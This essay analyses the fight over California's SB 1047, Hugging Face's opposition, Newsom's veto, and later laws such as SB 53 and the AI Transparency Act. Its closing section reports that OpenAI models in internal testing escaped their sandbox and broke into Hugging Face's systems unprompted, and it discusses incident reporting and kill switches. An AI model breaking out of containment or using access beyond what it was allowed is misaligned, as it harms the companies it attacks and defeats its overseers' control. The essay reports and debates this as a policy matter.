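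That *Open Letter* began with three computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley: Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. It argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small businesses. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University. Employees of Meta, Nvidia and IBM also signed, as did seven people from Black Forest Labs, which publishes open image models. The list of signatories has 228 entries, but at least four people appear twice. Nobody listed Hugging Face as their affiliation, and neither Ng nor Howard signed.

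Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, added a comment that described Hugging Face's commercial problem well. He wrote that the open-model community relied on models that large organisations had trained, and that the bill would make publishing them far too risky.

### Coordination and agreement

Hugging Face's only documented joint action on SB 1047 was the August letter with Mozilla and EleutherAI. Its membership of the AI Alliance connected it to Meta, IBM and Howard's teaching organisation, Fast.ai, but that connection predates the bill. Howard and the joint letter both used the word-processor comparison. One may have borrowed it from the other, or it may have been a familiar way to talk about general-purpose software. No statement by Ng, LeCun or Andreessen Horowitz shows that they planned their opposition with Hugging Face.

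In late August, several trade and policy groups jointly asked Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) names eight of the signatories, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and Context Fund, but not Hugging Face. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the coalition accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith". It objected that the bill still regulated the development of models, which no change to the standard of care or the fine-tuning threshold could fix.

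### Anthropic's view and Hugging Face's silence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amendments had substantially improved the bill and that its benefits now likely outweighed its costs. He said Anthropic was not certain of this and still had some concerns. He valued the requirement that companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, and thought liability would encourage developers to prevent foreseeable harm.

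Anthropic had less to lose than the publishers of open models because it kept the weights of its Claude models private and already had a published safety policy. Its support is good evidence that a leading developer of closed models could accept the bill's duties, but much weaker evidence that Meta could have published a model above the threshold without taking on a legal risk it could not measure.

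Hugging Face appears to have made no public statement of its own on the amended bill before the veto. The August letter it signed addressed the July text. Mozilla added an update to its post of that letter on 30 August, but the update gives only Mozilla's view.

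## The veto, Delangue's case for regulating applications, and his position since

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom appeared with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's Dreamforce conference and said the bill might harm open source. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom was worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

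Newsom was also concerned about California's economy. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, Bloomberg reported in *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). But he also felt a responsibility to address some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent that day.

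### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, did not mention open source. His main objection was to the bill's thresholds. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, for example whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

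Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener answered that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those complaints are compatible, since a computing threshold can miss a dangerous small model and catch a harmless large one. But the danger of small models is a weak reason to leave large ones without rules, because legislators could widen the bill or pass a second one. Wiener said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text.

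Newsom's complaint about how the bill treated uses of AI was also partly mistaken. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, but SB 1047 set no standards for particular functions. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill, because those duties fell on the model's developer and concerned critical harm.

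Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow, because Newsom had just warned about a chilling effect, which a broader bill would have made worse. Mowshowitz thought that concern for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambition explained the veto better. The only person he found who took even some of the stated reasons at face value was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised the bill.

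The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The bill had passed the 80-member Assembly with 48 votes, six short of two-thirds, and the veto stood.

### Delangue's reaction

After the veto, Delangue called SB 1047 "a bad bill for the ecosystem" and for science, in a post that a news aggregator reproduced. He argued that lawmakers should regulate final applications, as they do with software, and that open science and open source counter the concentration of power.

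This went further than the August letter, which was mostly a request for better drafting. If the law should regulate only applications, no new definition or threshold could have fixed SB 1047.

Delangue's first argument overlaps with Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how people used models. But Newsom's main objection was awkward for Hugging Face, because he thought the bill was flawed in exempting smaller models, and nearly every model on the Hub was far too small to be covered. Newsom also did not mention the concentration of power. Nancy Pelosi came closer to Delangue on that point when she thanked the governor for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill would not have applied to either group.

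Open weights spread power in one sense, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and study a model without asking its developer. They do much less to spread the ability to train one, and Meta, which published the largest open weights, was one of the world's biggest companies. SB 1047 would have concentrated power further if it had led Meta to keep its next models private. But Wiener also saw himself as opposing concentrated power, and called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations".

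### Regulating applications or models

Delangue's post only outlined the case for regulating applications. The full argument is that the legal duty should fall on the company that sells an application, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same weights can summarise a patient's notes or write an advertisement, and a mistake matters far more in the first case. The developer of the weights does not know what other people will build with them, but a company that sells a note-taking product to hospitals knows how the model will be used. It can test the model on that task, restrict who uses it and have a doctor check the results. The law treats other software in roughly this way. American regulators review the software in a pacemaker, but nobody needs a licence to publish a programming language.

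Publishing the weights makes the argument stronger, because the developer then has no way to supervise what others do with the model. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* that a developer who had tested a model properly could be liable after someone else modified it and caused harm. He compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that might go into something dangerous.

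This works well for the hospital, but like Ng's version of the argument, it fails against terrorists, who would ignore the rules. "If you open the weights, you have zero control," Mowshowitz wrote. The developer is the last law-abiding party who can make the model itself safer, and can do so only before release.

Surman's comparison also helps the other side, because governments restrict raw materials when the possible harm is severe enough. They control enriched uranium, and the European Union bars the general public from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate, which people have used in bombs.

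A defender of Delangue's view could reply that a criminal needs more than a model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and power companies can repair security flaws before an attacker finds them. Such defences work against misuse of any model, including one from a country where California's law doesn't apply. They are a good reason not to depend on model developers alone, but they will sometimes fail, so they don't show that developers should have no duties.

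The economist Samuel Hammond made a more practical objection, predicting that the bill's opponents "will regret not accepting the narrow approach when they had the chance". SB 1047 would have covered a handful of companies, whereas rules on applications could reach anyone who puts a model into a product. Mowshowitz, who quoted Hammond, expected an ever longer list of things that AI products must and must not do, often without SB 1047's allowance for reasonable care. He doubted that open models would escape these rules. Ball also worried about paperwork, since one of Newsom's executive orders already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

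Mowshowitz had a good example in AB 2013, a California law that Newsom had just signed. From 2026 it requires developers to publish information about the training data for any generative AI system they offer to Californians. It has no cost or computing threshold and no exemption for open models, and it also covers people who substantially modify someone else's system. A hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model on the Hub may have duties under AB 2013, though SB 1047 would have imposed none. But AB 2013 applies when someone releases a system, whatever its use, so it is better evidence of the effects of dropping a size threshold than of what rules on applications would look like.

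His other example was the European Union's AI Act, which he expected use-based regulation in California to resemble. A reader objected in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the Act regulates models too, with extra duties for those that pose a systemic risk, whether open or closed. The Act is therefore a poor example of a law that regulates only uses, though it does show that legislators can regulate both. Its heaviest duties on applications apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, so the burden on small firms depends a good deal on how lawmakers write the rules.

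Hammond's warning matters for Hugging Face because rules on applications would fall on many of the businesses that pay it. SB 1047 instead threatened the company's supply of large free models. Hugging Face had reason to fear the bill more, but its customers might have preferred SB 1047 to a long list of rules on AI products.

Share prices offer a rough test of whether the bill would have hurt the industry as a whole. Mowshowitz found no major movement in large technology stocks on 17 September, when the bill's odds fell, or on 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. He put most weight on Nvidia, which would suffer from any serious slowdown in AI. Investors apparently did not expect SB 1047 to cause one. Share prices don't test Delangue's narrower complaint, because the bill could have harmed open models and academic research without much effect on Nvidia's sales.

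### Evidence of influence

In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Ng thanked Delangue for championing openness, which is the most direct evidence that Delangue helped defeat the bill. Ng also thanked the investor Martin Casado for organising "significant community efforts", Chris Lengerich for legal analysis, and Fei-Fei Li and her institute at Stanford for connecting with politicians. But Ng was congratulating his own side and gave no sign of knowing how Newsom had reached his decision.

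When Newsom announced the veto, he named Li as one of three experts who would help lead the state's work on safeguards for generative AI.

Eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, also pressed Newsom in a letter on 15 August, Roll Call reported. They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", which resembles Newsom's later demand for evidence. They also wrote that developers could not fully control their users and might be unable to certify some outcomes without undermining users' privacy.

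Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had made almost the same argument about privacy a week earlier. Their letter may have reached the House members before it was published, but the bill's critics had been making similar points for months.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. The investor Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom after the veto. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry had urged Newsom to sign the bill. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which worked with Ball on neutral wording, 62 percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

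In an interview with the Los Angeles Times (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*), Newsom said that a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He did not name the caller. His Dreamforce remark shows that he had heard the open-source argument, but it could have come from Mozilla, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz or Congress. The public evidence does not connect the veto to Delangue in particular.

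### SB 53 and the AI Transparency Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on the largest models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In July 2025, Wiener used the group's recommendations to turn another of his bills, SB 53, into what his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* called a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

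SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. It omits SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases and its duty of reasonable care over modified copies, the part that most worried publishers of open weights.

SB 53 still regulates models. It applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, even though Newsom had objected to judging danger by computing power. Its duties on developers are much lighter than SB 1047's, but the state did not adopt Delangue's principle that the law should regulate applications.

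In 2026 Hugging Face joined a coalition seeking changes to California's AI Transparency Act, which Newsom had signed the same month he vetoed SB 1047. The act requires providers of widely used generative AI systems to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed the system's ability to add these marks. This requirement is hard to reconcile with ordinary open licences, which are meant to be permanent.

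Legislators extended the act in 2025 so that, from 2027, a site that offers model weights for download may not knowingly provide systems that fail to add the marks. This rule applies to the Hub directly, whereas SB 1047 would have affected it mainly through other companies' decisions. On this point, Hammond's prediction that opponents would regret losing the narrower bill looks fairly accurate.

### The 2026 break-in

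In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED explained in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 defines reportable incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk.

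OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because of its "multiple state pathways", and that "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He has a reasonable case. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, since a break-in at one company falls far short of a critical harm. But the bill would also have required developers to secure a model and be able to shut it down, starting before training, so those duties would have applied during OpenAI's tests if the models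 were large enough.

The incident is a problem for Delangue's 2024 argument for regulating applications, because the models were still in testing and there was no final application to regulate. But the models were closed, so their behaviour gives no reason to restrict the publication of weights.

Delangue's response was mixed. In early August he called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. But he did not go as far as supporting proposed legislation that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model that had escaped control. By mid-September he was arguing that existing cyber laws were probably enough to govern AI, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*.

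These positions are hard to reconcile, because the July incident had just shown that California's AI law did not require the kind of report he wanted. He may have meant that existing law was enough to punish an attack, but even that is doubtful. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer system without permission. It clearly covers someone who tells an AI agent to break in, but a company whose agent does so unprompted during a test could argue that it never intended the intrusion. The victim might still sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done.

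In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Senator Scott Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called for an independently verified agreement among AI companies to pace development until safety research catches up.

Newsom also moved back towards the bill he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026 he ordered two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how California could require outside safety evaluators, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for AI models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Five days later he appointed four expert advisers (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

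For Hugging Face, much depends on whether a new shutdown rule would keep SB 1047's exemption for copies outside the developer's control.
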